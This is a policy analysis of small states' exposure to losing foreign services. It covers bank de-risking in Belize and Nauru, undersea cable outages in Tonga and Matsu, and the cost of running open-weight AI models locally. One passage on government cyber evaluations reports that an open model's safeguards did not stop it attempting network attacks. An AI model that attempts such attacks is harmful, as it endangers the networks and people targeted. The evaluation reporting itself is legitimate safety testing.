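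The FSB combined SWIFT data with a survey of 300 banks in 50 jurisdictions (ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2017)). Rice and von Peter report that about 40 percent of these banks cited a change in business strategy as a reason for ending relationships, about a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, and about 22 percent cited compliance or reputation.

These reasons are hard to separate. If a bank has to spend $150,000 a year checking a customer that brings in $100,000, it may report that the relationship is unprofitable, even though most of the cost comes from complying with anti-money-laundering laws. A bank that reports a "change in strategy" may also be acting out of fear of fines.

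Banks had reason to fear prosecution and fines. In 2014 the US Department of Justice signalled that American courts could try cases over any transaction that threatened the integrity of the US financial system, according to IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade*. The South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking* attributes banks' wholesale retreat from some countries to penalties such as a record US$9 billion fine. Standard Chartered gave thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates about a month's notice that it would close their accounts.

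Rice and von Peter also analysed statistically which countries lost the most correspondents. Countries that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, repeatedly listed as high-risk lost 20 to 25 percentage points more than others. Offshore financial centres lost about 11 points more, at least before they accounted for other risks. Countries with faster economic growth and growing trade kept more of their correspondents.

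A country's size made little difference in most of the economists' calculations, which is surprising given the losses of small islands. Many small islands are also offshore centres or have weak financial supervision, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The economists call their analysis preliminary, and it treats each country separately, so it could miss cases where a bank left a whole region at once.

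### What the withdrawal cost

Rice and von Peter find that countries rarely lost all access to international payments, because payments could usually take a longer route through other banks. They cite World Bank case studies of eight emerging economies, where the effect on the wider economy was limited because local banks managed with fewer and sometimes more expensive correspondent banks.

Rice and von Peter find little sign that the banks' retreat made payments more expensive over time, but payments do cost more in countries with less access to correspondent banks. The withdrawal may not have caused those higher prices, since a small, remote market would probably have high fees and few correspondents anyway.

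In a World Bank survey, about half of the 110 banking authorities reported a decline in correspondent relationships (TXF News' *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*). An exporter whose local bank loses its only correspondent may have no way to collect payment in foreign currency. Small firms such as farms and workshops were most at risk because they usually don't have an account abroad, as a large company might.

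### Belize

Belize, a Central American country of about 400,000 people, lost 83 percent of its correspondent relationships between 2013 and 2016. Chow and El Khoury (2018) studied the case for the IMF in *Belize Selected Issues Paper*, using accounting data from the country's banks. From mid-2015 to early 2016, correspondents closed more than two-thirds of their accounts with domestic banks. The largest locally owned bank lost all its correspondents, and the central bank lost two of its five. Only one of the ten licensed banks, a Canadian one, lost none.

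The correspondents mostly gave no specific reasons for withdrawing. Chow and El Khoury think the likely cause was low payment volumes combined with a risky offshore industry. In 2015 Belize had more than 63,000 registered international business companies, roughly one for every six inhabitants, and the authorities often could not tell who really owned them. A correspondent handling a payment for a Belizean bank might therefore have been moving money for a criminal without knowing it.

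Banks in Belize stopped clearing cheques in US dollars, and wire transfers took longer. Importers and exporters lost income because they could not complete transactions. At one domestic bank, the fee for a wire transfer reportedly rose from about US$100 in 2015 to US$300 in 2016. In September 2016 the IMF expected the economy to shrink by 1.5 percent that year, though this was partly because of a hurricane (IMF's *Belize* (2016)).

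Chow and El Khoury also looked at lending by eight Belizean banks between 2013 and 2017. Each extra dollar of payments from abroad was associated with about 17 cents more in lending. The link was only weakly statistically significant, and it may partly reflect good economic times, which can increase both payments from abroad and demand for loans.

By 2018 all the affected banks had found replacements or other ways to make payments, and the wire fee had fallen to between US$30 and US$40. But the replacements were weaker. The number of large, systemically important banks serving Belize fell from five in mid-2015 to two at the end of 2017, while the number of smaller banks and payment companies rose from ten to 17. Two of the smaller banks handled about half of all dollar payments, so Belize could easily have lost much of its access again.

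The main new supplier was a British bank that acted as an intermediary between Belizean banks and a large American one. It inspected the Belizean banks on site and assured the American bank that their controls were adequate. These checks probably helped more than domestic reform. Belize had tightened its money-laundering laws in 2013, 2014 and 2015, but correspondent banks still left. They returned in this weaker form while Chow and El Khoury still found serious gaps in the supervision of banks and offshore companies.

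Reform may still have made it easier to attract replacement correspondent banks, and in 2017 Belize went further and banned shares that belong to whoever holds the certificate. But new laws do little to increase the volume of payments. Banks reportedly paid correspondents about US$145,000 a year in maintenance fees in 2017. That adds US$14.50 to the cost of each transfer for a bank that makes 10,000 a year, and US$145 for one that makes 1,000.

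### Nauru

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, uses the Australian dollar, and its only bank was an agency of Australia's Bendigo Bank. In November 2023 Bendigo Bank (2023) announced with the government that it would leave by December 2024. The bank wanted to simplify its business and concentrate on Australia, and Nauru was its only foreign operation. Bendigo Bank did not mention money laundering, so better financial supervision might not have kept it in Nauru.

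Bendigo Bank's announcement that it would leave Nauru worried businesses, households and government offices, and Australian officials looked for another Australian bank to take over. Meanwhile, the state-owned Bank of China signed a memorandum with Nauru to explore solutions and sent a large delegation to the island. Islands Business' *Bendigo Bank delays exit from Nauru* reports that Australia's search intensified after this visit. Bendigo postponed its departure by six months, to June 2025.

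On 9 December 2024, Australia and Nauru signed a treaty that promised Nauruans continued access to banking. The Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, agreed to open on the island, and the Australian government also promised Nauru financial support (Australian Government's *Nauru-Australia Treaty* (2024)).

The treaty also covers security and telecommunications, according to the Lowy Institute's *New treaty ties Nauru Australia banks security telecommunications*. Nauru needs Australia's agreement to work with other countries in these areas or in banking. Australia can therefore veto a future offer from the Bank of China, which had been Nauru's best source of leverage.

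The handover went fairly smoothly. Bendigo ended its counter services on a Friday, and Commonwealth Bank soon opened at two sites and began issuing debit cards. Existing Bendigo cards still worked in shops and cash machines during the change (Fiji Global News' *Banking shake up in Nauru*). Nauru kept a bank, but it needed about a year and a half of notice and a neighbour willing to intervene.

### Customer checks and the World Bank project

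Better compliance has limits in the Pacific too. An Australian government study found that remittances to the Pacific islands carried a low overall risk of money laundering, and a New Zealand study found the same for small family transfers. The World Bank accepts both findings, but notes that none of six Pacific countries assessed between 2018 and 2023 scored above "moderate" for supervising its banks' controls. It considers better compliance necessary, but not enough to stop banks from leaving, because compliance does not make the market bigger.

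Shared customer checks could reduce the cost. If eight countries used one electronic system to verify identities, a correspondent bank could inspect it once instead of studying eight systems. Regional projects of this kind began in the Pacific but never came into use, partly because the countries could not reconcile their laws and data-protection rules.

In August 2024 the World Bank approved a more ambitious plan, with US$68 million in grants and loans (World Bank (2024)). It later described the project as a US$77 million programme for eight countries. The money is meant to pay a large bank to stand by and step in temporarily if a country loses, or is about to lose, its last correspondent in an important currency. This bank would check local banks in advance, because finding a new correspondent usually takes six to nine months.

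The plan suits the problem well, but it has been slow to start. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the project had used only 0.6 percent of its money by the end of 2025 and had missed its targets for the year. The Forum, the region's main intergovernmental organisation, had hired seven staff, opened an office and shortlisted three providers, and it hoped to sign a contract by June 2026.

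The project is difficult partly because its parts depend on each other. The World Bank needs data from local banks to finish an index of how secure each country's access is. The Forum needs the index to set rules for which banks qualify for help, and the emergency provider has to approve those rules. By the end of 2025, only one of the four pilot countries, Samoa, had submitted all its data.

In June 2026 the Forum's secretary general, Baron Divavesi Waqa, said the office was well established and he hoped it would start to address individual countries' problems (PINA, *Forum expands effort to tackle Correspondent Banking challenges across Pacific*, 2026). The project's steering committee was still discussing a feasibility study for a regional payment system (Ganivatu, *Pacific advances efforts to strengthen banking links*, 2026). Neither article mentions a contract with an emergency bank.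 So nearly two years after approval, the project had not restored service to anyone, although it may have helped governments prepare.

The regional payment system could eventually do more than the emergency bank, because it would combine small payments from several countries into a volume a correspondent bank might find worth handling. Japan also plans to help (PINA, *Japan to help Pacific island nations create payment processor*, 2026). But Pacific leaders are losing patience. Marshall Islands President Hilda Heine opened the June meeting by urging governments to act on financial exclusion rather than just discuss it (Tawanakoro, *Pacific leaders told to move on financial exclusion, not just discuss it*, 2026).

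### Australia's guarantee for ANZ

Australia has also paid, in effect, to keep an existing bank in the region. ANZ, a large Australian bank, operates in nine Pacific countries. In March 2025 it announced that the Australian government would guarantee up to A$2 billion in connection with its Pacific operations for ten years (ANZ, 2025). ANZ would pay an annual fee and invest another A$50 million in its Pacific business. It also set aside A$1 billion to lend to infrastructure projects over ten years, if they met its usual risk standards (ANZ, 2025).

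The guarantee addresses the problem that the Pacific is too small to matter much to ANZ. Rogers reports in *ANZ secures $2bn Pacific guarantee* that the bank made a profit of A$60 million there in 2024, and that the region was only 0.35 percent of its business. The US$9 billion fine from the previous decade equals more than 200 years of that profit. ANZ had no particular reason to expect such a fine, but its managers could reasonably have asked whether the Pacific was worth even a small risk.

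A guarantee reduces the bank's potential losses, so the bank can hold less of its own money in reserve. The Australian government says the guarantee is not a subsidy because ANZ pays a fee. Devpolicy Blog's *The Pacific Banking Guarantee Act* argues convincingly that ANZ would have had no reason to agree if the fee equalled the benefit.

The fee and other terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much service Australia is buying. A second article on Devpolicy Blog calls for more disclosure, but concedes that ANZ might have refused a public deal. ANZ was in a strong bargaining position because it had a wider presence in the Pacific than Westpac, its main Australian rival there, and had clearly considered leaving. It had not left, so the guarantee preserved a service rather than restoring one, and nobody can be sure what the bank would have done without it.

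Australia's motives were partly strategic. The Treasurer presented the law as a way to protect the Pacific's financial links, but commentators also saw an attempt to keep Chinese state-owned banks out, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 52, 2024-25* (2025). Pacific countries benefit from Australia's rivalry with China for now, but Australia might not renew the guarantee if it stopped worrying about China.

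### How AI companies differ from banks

In small states, AI companies face the same fixed costs, risk of penalties and small revenues as the banks did. The main AI companies still serve nearly all of these states, including some that banks were keen to leave.

One reason is that adding a country costs an AI company very little, while a correspondent bank has to examine each new respondent bank and often the local laws and supervisors.

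AI companies also have fewer people to check. A correspondent bank is exposed to its respondent's customers, whom it has never met, and to the hidden owners of their companies, while an AI company mostly deals with its own account holders. The exception is an API customer that builds a product for other people. An Estonian software firm that passes on requests from thousands of users poses much the same problem for an AI company as a Belizean bank did for its correspondents. If governments made AI companies responsible for those users, small software firms in small countries could be among the first to lose access.

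An AI service should be easier to replace than a correspondent bank, because a less capable model can still do part of the work, whereas a payment that never arrives is useless. A ministry with flexible software could probably switch models in much less time than the six to nine months banks need to find a new correspondent.

There are far fewer frontier AI companies than banks. Belize escaped isolation because 17 smaller banks and payment companies were willing to serve it, some of them with access to the large American banks that had left. A company that resells a frontier model can't replace the developer in the same way, because it loses the model too if the developer withdraws it.

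AI customers may also get much less warning. Bendigo gave Nauru more than a year's notice, then stayed another six months because the island wasn't ready. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, a customer could have received 30 days' notice.

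## What do broken undersea cables show about depending on one link?

Nauru had more than a year to prepare for losing its bank, but an island whose undersea cable breaks usually gets no warning. Most small islands connect to the rest of the world through one or two of these cables. When someone in Tonga asks a chatbot a question, a local network carries it to a landing station on the coast. Equipment there turns it into pulses of light and sends them through a fibre-optic cable to Fiji, 827 kilometres away. Other cables carry the question to a data centre abroad, and the answer comes back the same way.

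Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of data traffic between continents, according to the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, prepared the report with the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body.

### How cables fail and who repairs them

The ICPC counted more than 170 cable repairs worldwide in 2025, ITU reports. Fishing causes about 40 percent of faults and ships' anchors about 25 percent. The number of faults has stayed fairly steady over the past decade while the total length of cable has grown by more than 70 percent (ITU), so faults per kilometre have fallen by roughly 40 percent. According to Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity*, most faults cause no noticeable problems for users.

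Cables can also fail without anything hitting them. In August 2026 the Manatua cable between Samoa and French Polynesia developed an electrical fault near a repeater, a device that boosts the light signal. Internet service deteriorated in Niue and the Cook Islands, and the cable's owners had to find a specialist ship before they could start a permanent repair (PINA's *Manatua Consortium mobilises repair effort after Submarine Cable fault disrupts internet services* (2026)).

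The ITU report breaks a typical repair into seven steps:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Locate the fault with tests from the shore | 1–3 days |
| Prepare a ship, spare parts and permits | 3–5 days |
| Sail to the fault | 2–5 days, but more than 10 in remote areas |
| Recover the cable and cut out the damaged part | Hours to several days |
| Join in new cable | 1–3 days |
| Lay the cable again and bury it | 1–2 days |
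| Test it and restore service | Less than 1 day |

These steps add up to between eight days and about three weeks if nothing goes wrong. But the average wait before a repair begins rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. From 2007 to 2024, the average was 22.7 days and the median only 8, because a few very long waits raised the average. The ITU report attributes the delays mainly to slow permits, since the numbers of repairs and repair ships have stayed stable.

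How soon a repair starts also depends on how far away the repair ship is. Repairs start within about two days in South Africa, which has a repair ship in Cape Town, while a single ship covers the South Pacific from Australia to Hawaii. About 70 ships worldwide can repair cables, but only 20 to 25 are reserved for repairs or on long-term charter, according to Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026). Recorded Future finds that five companies own more than half of the ships that lay and maintain cables. A new repair ship costs $100 million to $150 million, or 20 to 30 percent of Tonga's yearly economic output. About two-thirds of maintenance ships will reach the end of their service life by 2040 (TeleGeography's *It's Going to Take $3 Billion to Ensure Submarine Cable Repair Ships*).

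### Tonga, 2019 and 2022

A ship's anchor broke Tonga's only international cable in 2019, according to Reuters' *How engineers will repair the undersea communications cable*. The repair took nearly two weeks (Cloudflare's *Tonga's likely lengthy Internet outage*). Tonga then signed a 15-year contract with the satellite company Kacific for backup service, but the service never started. *Loss of Tonga's telecommunication* (Schia, Gjesvik and Rødningen, 2022) attributes this to a financial disagreement. Kacific said it was waiting for the government to activate the contract.

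On 15 January 2022 an undersea volcano erupted and broke both Tonga's international cable and the domestic cable linking its islands. International phone calls and internet traffic stopped. Officials struggled to reach the outer islands or tell other countries what they needed, so Australia and New Zealand had to send air force planes to survey the damage. Reuters reports that the main telecoms companies took five days to get a satellite connection, and that volcanic ash interfered with satellite phones. The satellite companies never supplied more than 12.5 percent of the capacity the country needed.

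The repair ship, *Reliance*, was in Papua New Guinea, 4,700 kilometres away, and took ten days to arrive (Euronews' *Tonga is finally back online* (2022)). The ship had to collect materials in Samoa, and telecoms companies elsewhere in the Pacific supplied extra cable because Tonga did not have enough spare. The crew then spent 20 days replacing 92 kilometres of cable (Cloudflare's *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* (2022)). The main island regained service on 22 February, after 38 days. The outer islands waited far longer, and that autumn the domestic cable was still not due to be completed until April 2023.

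Schia and colleagues do not quantify the economic damage, but they stress the interruption to money sent home by Tongans abroad. If remittances equal 43 percent of an economy of about half a billion dollars, roughly $22 million would normally arrive in 38 days. Relatives could send much of it later, so Tonga did not lose all of it, but families that needed food and water after the tsunami could not wait five weeks.

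### The Matsu islands, 2023 and 2025

Taiwan governs the Matsu islands, whose 13,000 people live less than 20 kilometres from the coast of China. The islands are not a state, but they have about as many inhabitants as Nauru, and in 2023 they had two undersea cables.

A Chinese fishing boat reportedly broke the first cable on 2 February, and hardly anyone noticed. A Chinese cargo ship reportedly broke the second six days later. Taiwan's government stopped short of calling the damage deliberate, and there was no direct evidence against the ships (PBS's *Taiwan blames Chinese ships for cut internet cables*).

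Matsu's main telecoms company switched to a microwave radio link from a mountain in Taipei. The link carried 2.2 gigabits per second, about a quarter of the 8 to 9 that the islands normally used. Residents lost much more than three-quarters of their service, because government offices, the military and hospitals had priority on the link. The Diplomat's *After Chinese Vessels Cut Matsu Internet Cables, Taiwan Shows Its Communications Resilience* (2023) reports that a text message took 15 to 20 minutes to send. Hotel booking sites and online shops were almost unreachable, and people sat outside the phone company's offices on winter nights to use its wifi.

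In early March engineers raised the link's capacity by only about 70 percent, to 3.8 gigabits per second, but text messages now took around a minute and many businesses could work online again. A repair ship from abroad fixed one of the cables on 31 March, after 50 days of limited access.

Both cables failed again in early 2025, this time from natural deterioration. The No. 3 cable broke on 15 January. The No. 2 cable malfunctioned a week later and failed completely on 16 February. By then Taiwan had expanded the microwave link to 12.6 gigabits per second, more than Matsu's peak demand of 9.5. In January the company activated it within an hour (Taipei Times (2025)), and cash machines, card payments and online banking kept working (Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan-Matsu Subsea Cable No.2 Completely Broken*). The same kind of double failure had disrupted the islands for 50 days in 2023,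 but this one caused little trouble because Taiwan had built a large enough backup.

### Why a second cable needs a different route

A second cable helps a great deal if the two fail for unrelated reasons. Matsu's two cables were damaged 30 times between 2017 and early 2023, but the islands seldom lost service because the other cable was usually working. If each cable is out of service for 20 days a year at random, both will be out at the same time for about one day a year.

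That calculation fails if a single event, which engineers call a common cause, can break both links. Tonga's government proposed a backup cable in January 2022, but many Tongans doubted its value because they expected a natural disaster to break both cables. They were probably right about a cable laid beside the first one, but one that left from another coast and avoided the volcano would have had a better chance of surviving.

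If both of an island's cables go to Fiji, an earthquake that damages Fiji's landing stations could cut off the island even if its own coast is unharmed. If both cables break, the same ship may also have to repair them one after the other. In 2025 the repair crew could start on Matsu's No. 2 cable only after finishing the No. 3.

### Satellites as a backup

Satellite links avoid the seabed and are the only realistic backup for many remote islands. Matsu's microwave link crossed about 200 kilometres of water, while the cable between Tonga and Fiji is four times as long. But Tonga's experience shows that satellites may carry little of a country's normal traffic if the country has to arrange the service after a disaster.

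Price is one obstacle to using satellites as a backup. In 2016 Kiribati, which then relied on satellites, had 150 megabits per second of international capacity at a wholesale price of $700 a month per megabit, or $105,000 a month for the whole country. At the same price, 8 gigabits per second for Matsu would have cost $5.6 million a month. Newer low-orbit satellites are probably much cheaper, but a government still has to pay for dishes and capacity that it hopes never to need.

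Satellites would be more useful for AI than these figures suggest, because text uses little bandwidth. A question and answer totalling 2,000 words take about 0.1 megabits. Even if formatting and encryption made each exchange ten times larger, Kiribati's 2016 connection could have carried 150 of them a second. A hospital could therefore keep using a model abroad over a low-capacity satellite link if the government reserved capacity for it. In Matsu, the whole population had to share the capacity that priority users left over.

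A satellite backup also makes an island dependent on another foreign company. Tonga had a contract with one satellite company, Kacific, but a dispute left it without service when the volcano erupted. Kacific eventually helped, as did companies from the United States and Luxembourg. Taiwan was testing a low-orbit satellite system in 2023, partly because SpaceX's Starlink had worked well in Ukraine. But an island that relied only on Starlink would depend on American companies for both its connection and many of the AI models it wanted to reach.

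### Who paid for the East Micronesia Cable

Cables are too expensive for most very small states to buy alone, so donors often pay. The East Micronesia Cable links Nauru, Tarawa in Kiribati, and Kosrae in the Federated States of Micronesia to an older cable, HANTRU-1. The World Bank led the first attempt to build it, a $72.6 million project. Barrett and Tian (2021) report in *Pacific undersea cable project sinks after U.S. warns against Chinese participation* that HMN Technologies, a Chinese company formerly called Huawei Marine Networks, bid more than 20 percent below its French-based and Japanese rivals.

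HANTRU-1 mainly serves the US government and leads to Guam, a US territory with large military bases. In 2020 the US warned Micronesia that Chinese companies had to cooperate with China's intelligence services, which China denies. Nauru also raised concerns. One of Barrett and Tian's sources said there was no practical way to exclude the Chinese bidder alone, so the evaluators ruled all three bids non-compliant. The World Bank officially said the bids had not met the tender's requirements.

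In December 2021 Australia, Japan and the United States announced that they would pay for the East Micronesia Cable themselves. The *East Micronesia Cable Project Business Case* (2024), from Australia's infrastructure fund for the Pacific (AIFFP), proposed funding it entirely with grants. Australia would pay the supplier directly after the islands' telecoms companies checked the work and its foreign ministry accepted the invoices. The United States would fund only the parts in Micronesia. The contract went to NEC, the Japanese bidder from the first round (AIFFP's *Implementation now underway on the East Micronesia Cable*).

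The finished East Micronesia Cable cost A$135 million, of which Australia paid about A$65 million (AIFFP, *Landmark six-nation partnership delivers East Micronesia Cable*). It began service in Nauru (Naoero in the local language) on 24 June 2026 (Tawanakoro, 2026, *Naoero's east Micronesia cable goes live, ending reliance on satellite internet*).

*The Owners Behind a Pacific Cable Partnership* (Yu, 2026) stresses that three island companies own the cable and had agreed in April 2019 how to build and run it, well before the donors' offer. The donors did not ask for their money back, but they gained influence. The business case aimed to make Australia a "partner of choice" for Pacific cables. The published version, which leaves out confidential material, contains no ban on Chinese suppliers, but another Chinese bid would have had little chance after Washington's warning. In Nauru, Australia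 can now also use the veto it gained in the 2024 treaty.

The islands did not have to pay the higher price of a non-Chinese cable, but the dispute probably delayed it by about two years. Companies first bid in 2020, and the donors planned to open a new tender in mid-2022. The cable also gives all three places the same onward route through HANTRU-1, so they still need satellites as a backup. A donor that paid for a small state's AI computing could similarly expect to influence which company's chips or models the state used.

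### Accidents and decisions

Almost everyone wants a broken cable repaired. Its owner loses money while it is out of service, and other countries may help. When Tonga's cable broke in 2022, it got help from neighbouring telecoms companies and from governments as far away as Luxembourg. The US government, by contrast, deliberately forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and defended its decision, so spare parts and offers of help from other countries would not have restored access.

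A government can reverse a decision faster than a crew can repair a cable. One letter restored access to Fable 5 after about 18 days, while Tonga's cable took 38 days to restore. But a government can also leave an order in force for years, whereas Tonga at least knew where the repair ship was and what its crew had to do.

Some cable cuts are deliberate too. Syria's state telecoms company blamed sabotage for damage to a cable to Egypt (Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*). In October 2026 Iranian officials said their country had plans to target cables under the Gulf (Hindustan Times' *Iran's threat to Gulf undersea cables* (2026)). Governments can also delay repairs to cables they did not damage. In March 2024 an African telecoms company said that approvals to repair its cable in the Red Sea could take up to eight weeks, and the work was not complete until July.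 Still, an attacker who cuts a cable does not usually control the repair ships, whereas a government that withdraws a model also decides when access can resume.

A backup is also easier to arrange for a cable than for an AI model. A satellite carries the same data at lower capacity, so a ministry's software still works if the link is fast enough. A replacement model needs testing first, and Tonga's unused satellite contract suggests that the ministry should do the testing before it needs the model.

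An island that uses a model run abroad can lose access if its cable breaks or the provider's service fails. The eruption left Tonga without a cable for 38 days, about 10 percent of 2022, so most Tongans could have used such a model for at most 90 percent of that year, even if the provider's service had never failed. Contracts with both an American and a Chinese company would not have helped, because the eruption would have cut off access to both at once. A model running on a computer in Tonga could have kept working if the computer had electricity.

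## Can models with downloadable weights replace a lost service?

An open-weight model running in Tonga would also have kept working through the June 2026 suspension, because nobody abroad could have switched it off. Its developer couldn't have changed or retired it either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this stability among the benefits of open-weight models. A Lao health service that spent three months checking a model's medical translations could keep using that model for as long as its machines lasted.

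The weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot's large open-weight model, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026), so a copy fits on a 2-terabyte disk that costs a few hundred dollars at most. Downloading them over the satellite connection Kiribati had in 2016 would have taken about 23 hours if nobody else in the country had used the internet. A government should make its copy before it needs one, because Washington might order Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main site for downloading weights, to take a model down.

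A government that has downloaded a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and it can't always get them even if it has the money. US export controls considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues' *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026).

The government also needs engineers who can install the model, keep it secure and repair it at night. Even with enough chips and engineers, its copy of the model will become outdated.

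### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

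On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days.

The lag for K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the 29 days that had passed since then brought it to 93. By this measure, a country that kept K3.1 Pro and got nothing newer would be about 15 months behind after another year.

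The gap in ability can also widen quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a separate index in October, three points below the best closed model (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), because companies had released better closed models in those six weeks.

Three months is probably a low estimate of the gap for practical work. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public questions.

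Epoch AI also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind the closed models handled best. So a ministry should test an open model on its own documents before relying on it as a substitute.

### The gap in cybersecurity

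Epoch's cybersecurity index combines several tests into one score. In October 2026 the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That was between the scores of GPT-5.4, a closed model from March (157), and GPT-5.5, from April (162). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* therefore estimates a lag of six to seven months. Some scores rest on only a few tests, and Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

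AISI reached a similar result in July by another method. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the long attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

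The same month, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it ahead of earlier open-weight models but well behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

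Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance from them. They add that Kimi K3's overall score is quite uncertain because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It reports similar performance, though neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, a lag of just under five months.

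| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

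A cyber-defence agency that lost its closed models could therefore fall back on downloadable models about as capable as the closed models of half a year earlier. The loss would still matter, but the agency would be far better off than with no model.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is somewhat larger, probably because the format includes some extra numbers and stores parts of the model more precisely. A common server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.1 terabytes in total, so the model doesn't fit on one. Holding the weights would take at least 12 such chips, with little memory left for users' conversations.

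Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips. Part of the model is divided into 896 "experts", sections that specialise during training. It uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which saves a lot of calculation. But the experts are spread across many chips that constantly have to exchange data, so the model runs most efficiently on a large group of chips with very fast connections. Moonshot has not published a minimum number, according to the hosting company Northflank.

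Suppose the government of a country of one million people buys 64 chips at $50,000 each, including their share of the servers and network, and uses them for four years. Each chip draws 1.6 kilowatts with cooling, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone has to be on call all 168 hours of the week, so allowing for holidays, the government needs at least five engineers. It hires a sixth to test and adapt the model, and each of the six costs $100,000 a year. These rough assumptions leave out the building and spare parts.

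A much smaller model is far easier to run. One with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a single chip. The government could buy eight chips, split them between two sites, and still have a working model if one site failed. It might manage with two engineers if it accepted slower repairs.

| | Kimi K3 | Model with 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
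| Chips | 64 at one site | 8 at two sites |
| Purchase price | $3.2 million | $400,000 |
| Purchase, per year over four years | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Power per year | $180,000 | $22,000 |
| Staff per year | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Total per year | $1.58 million | $322,000 |
| Per inhabitant per year | $1.58 | $0.32 |

The smaller model needs an eighth of the chips but costs a fifth as much, because staff costs don't fall with the size of the model. These fixed costs are hard to justify in the smallest states. The Kimi K3 cluster would cost about $16 per person a year in Tonga and about $130 in Nauru. Even the smaller system would cost $27 per person a year in Nauru, and the country might not find two engineers to run it.

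Buying the service from Moonshot would often be cheaper. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.9 cents. If 20,000 officials each made 20 such requests on 220 working days, the bill would be about $790,000 a year, half the cost of the cluster. Owning the machines would become cheaper at about 40 requests per official per day, if the cluster could handle that many. Below that level, the state would in effect be paying extra to insure itself against losing the service.

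A cheaper option is to run the small model every day, keep Kimi K3 on a disk, and rent chips for it in an emergency. Setup can be quick if someone has practised. The cloud company Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software, one day after Moonshot published the weights. But if a new order cut off many countries on the same day, they would all want to rent the same chips, so a government that relies on this plan should reserve some capacity in advance, perhaps with its neighbours.

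A small model may well be enough for translating letters or summarising files, as the Canton of Ticino found with Apertus, but it is a much weaker substitute for a programming agent that works for hours without help. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a similar division in the market, in which open models become very cheap for a task once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

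### Licences and the next version

Open-weight models are not always open source. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) counts a model as fully open only if the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has approved its licence. GLM-5.2 has the very permissive MIT licence, which is approved, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Kimi K3 has its own licence.

According to the cloud company Thunder Compute, Kimi K3's licence allows internal use and further training, but an organisation that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A ministry could therefore run the model for its own staff. A national telecoms company selling it to local banks would probably need Moonshot's permission, since such a company's revenue can easily exceed $20 million even in a small country. NVIDIA instead describes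 the licence as a modified MIT licence, so a government's lawyers should read the text that comes with the weights.

The previous model, Kimi K2, had a modified MIT licence. Moonshot tightened the terms for the next version and could do so again.

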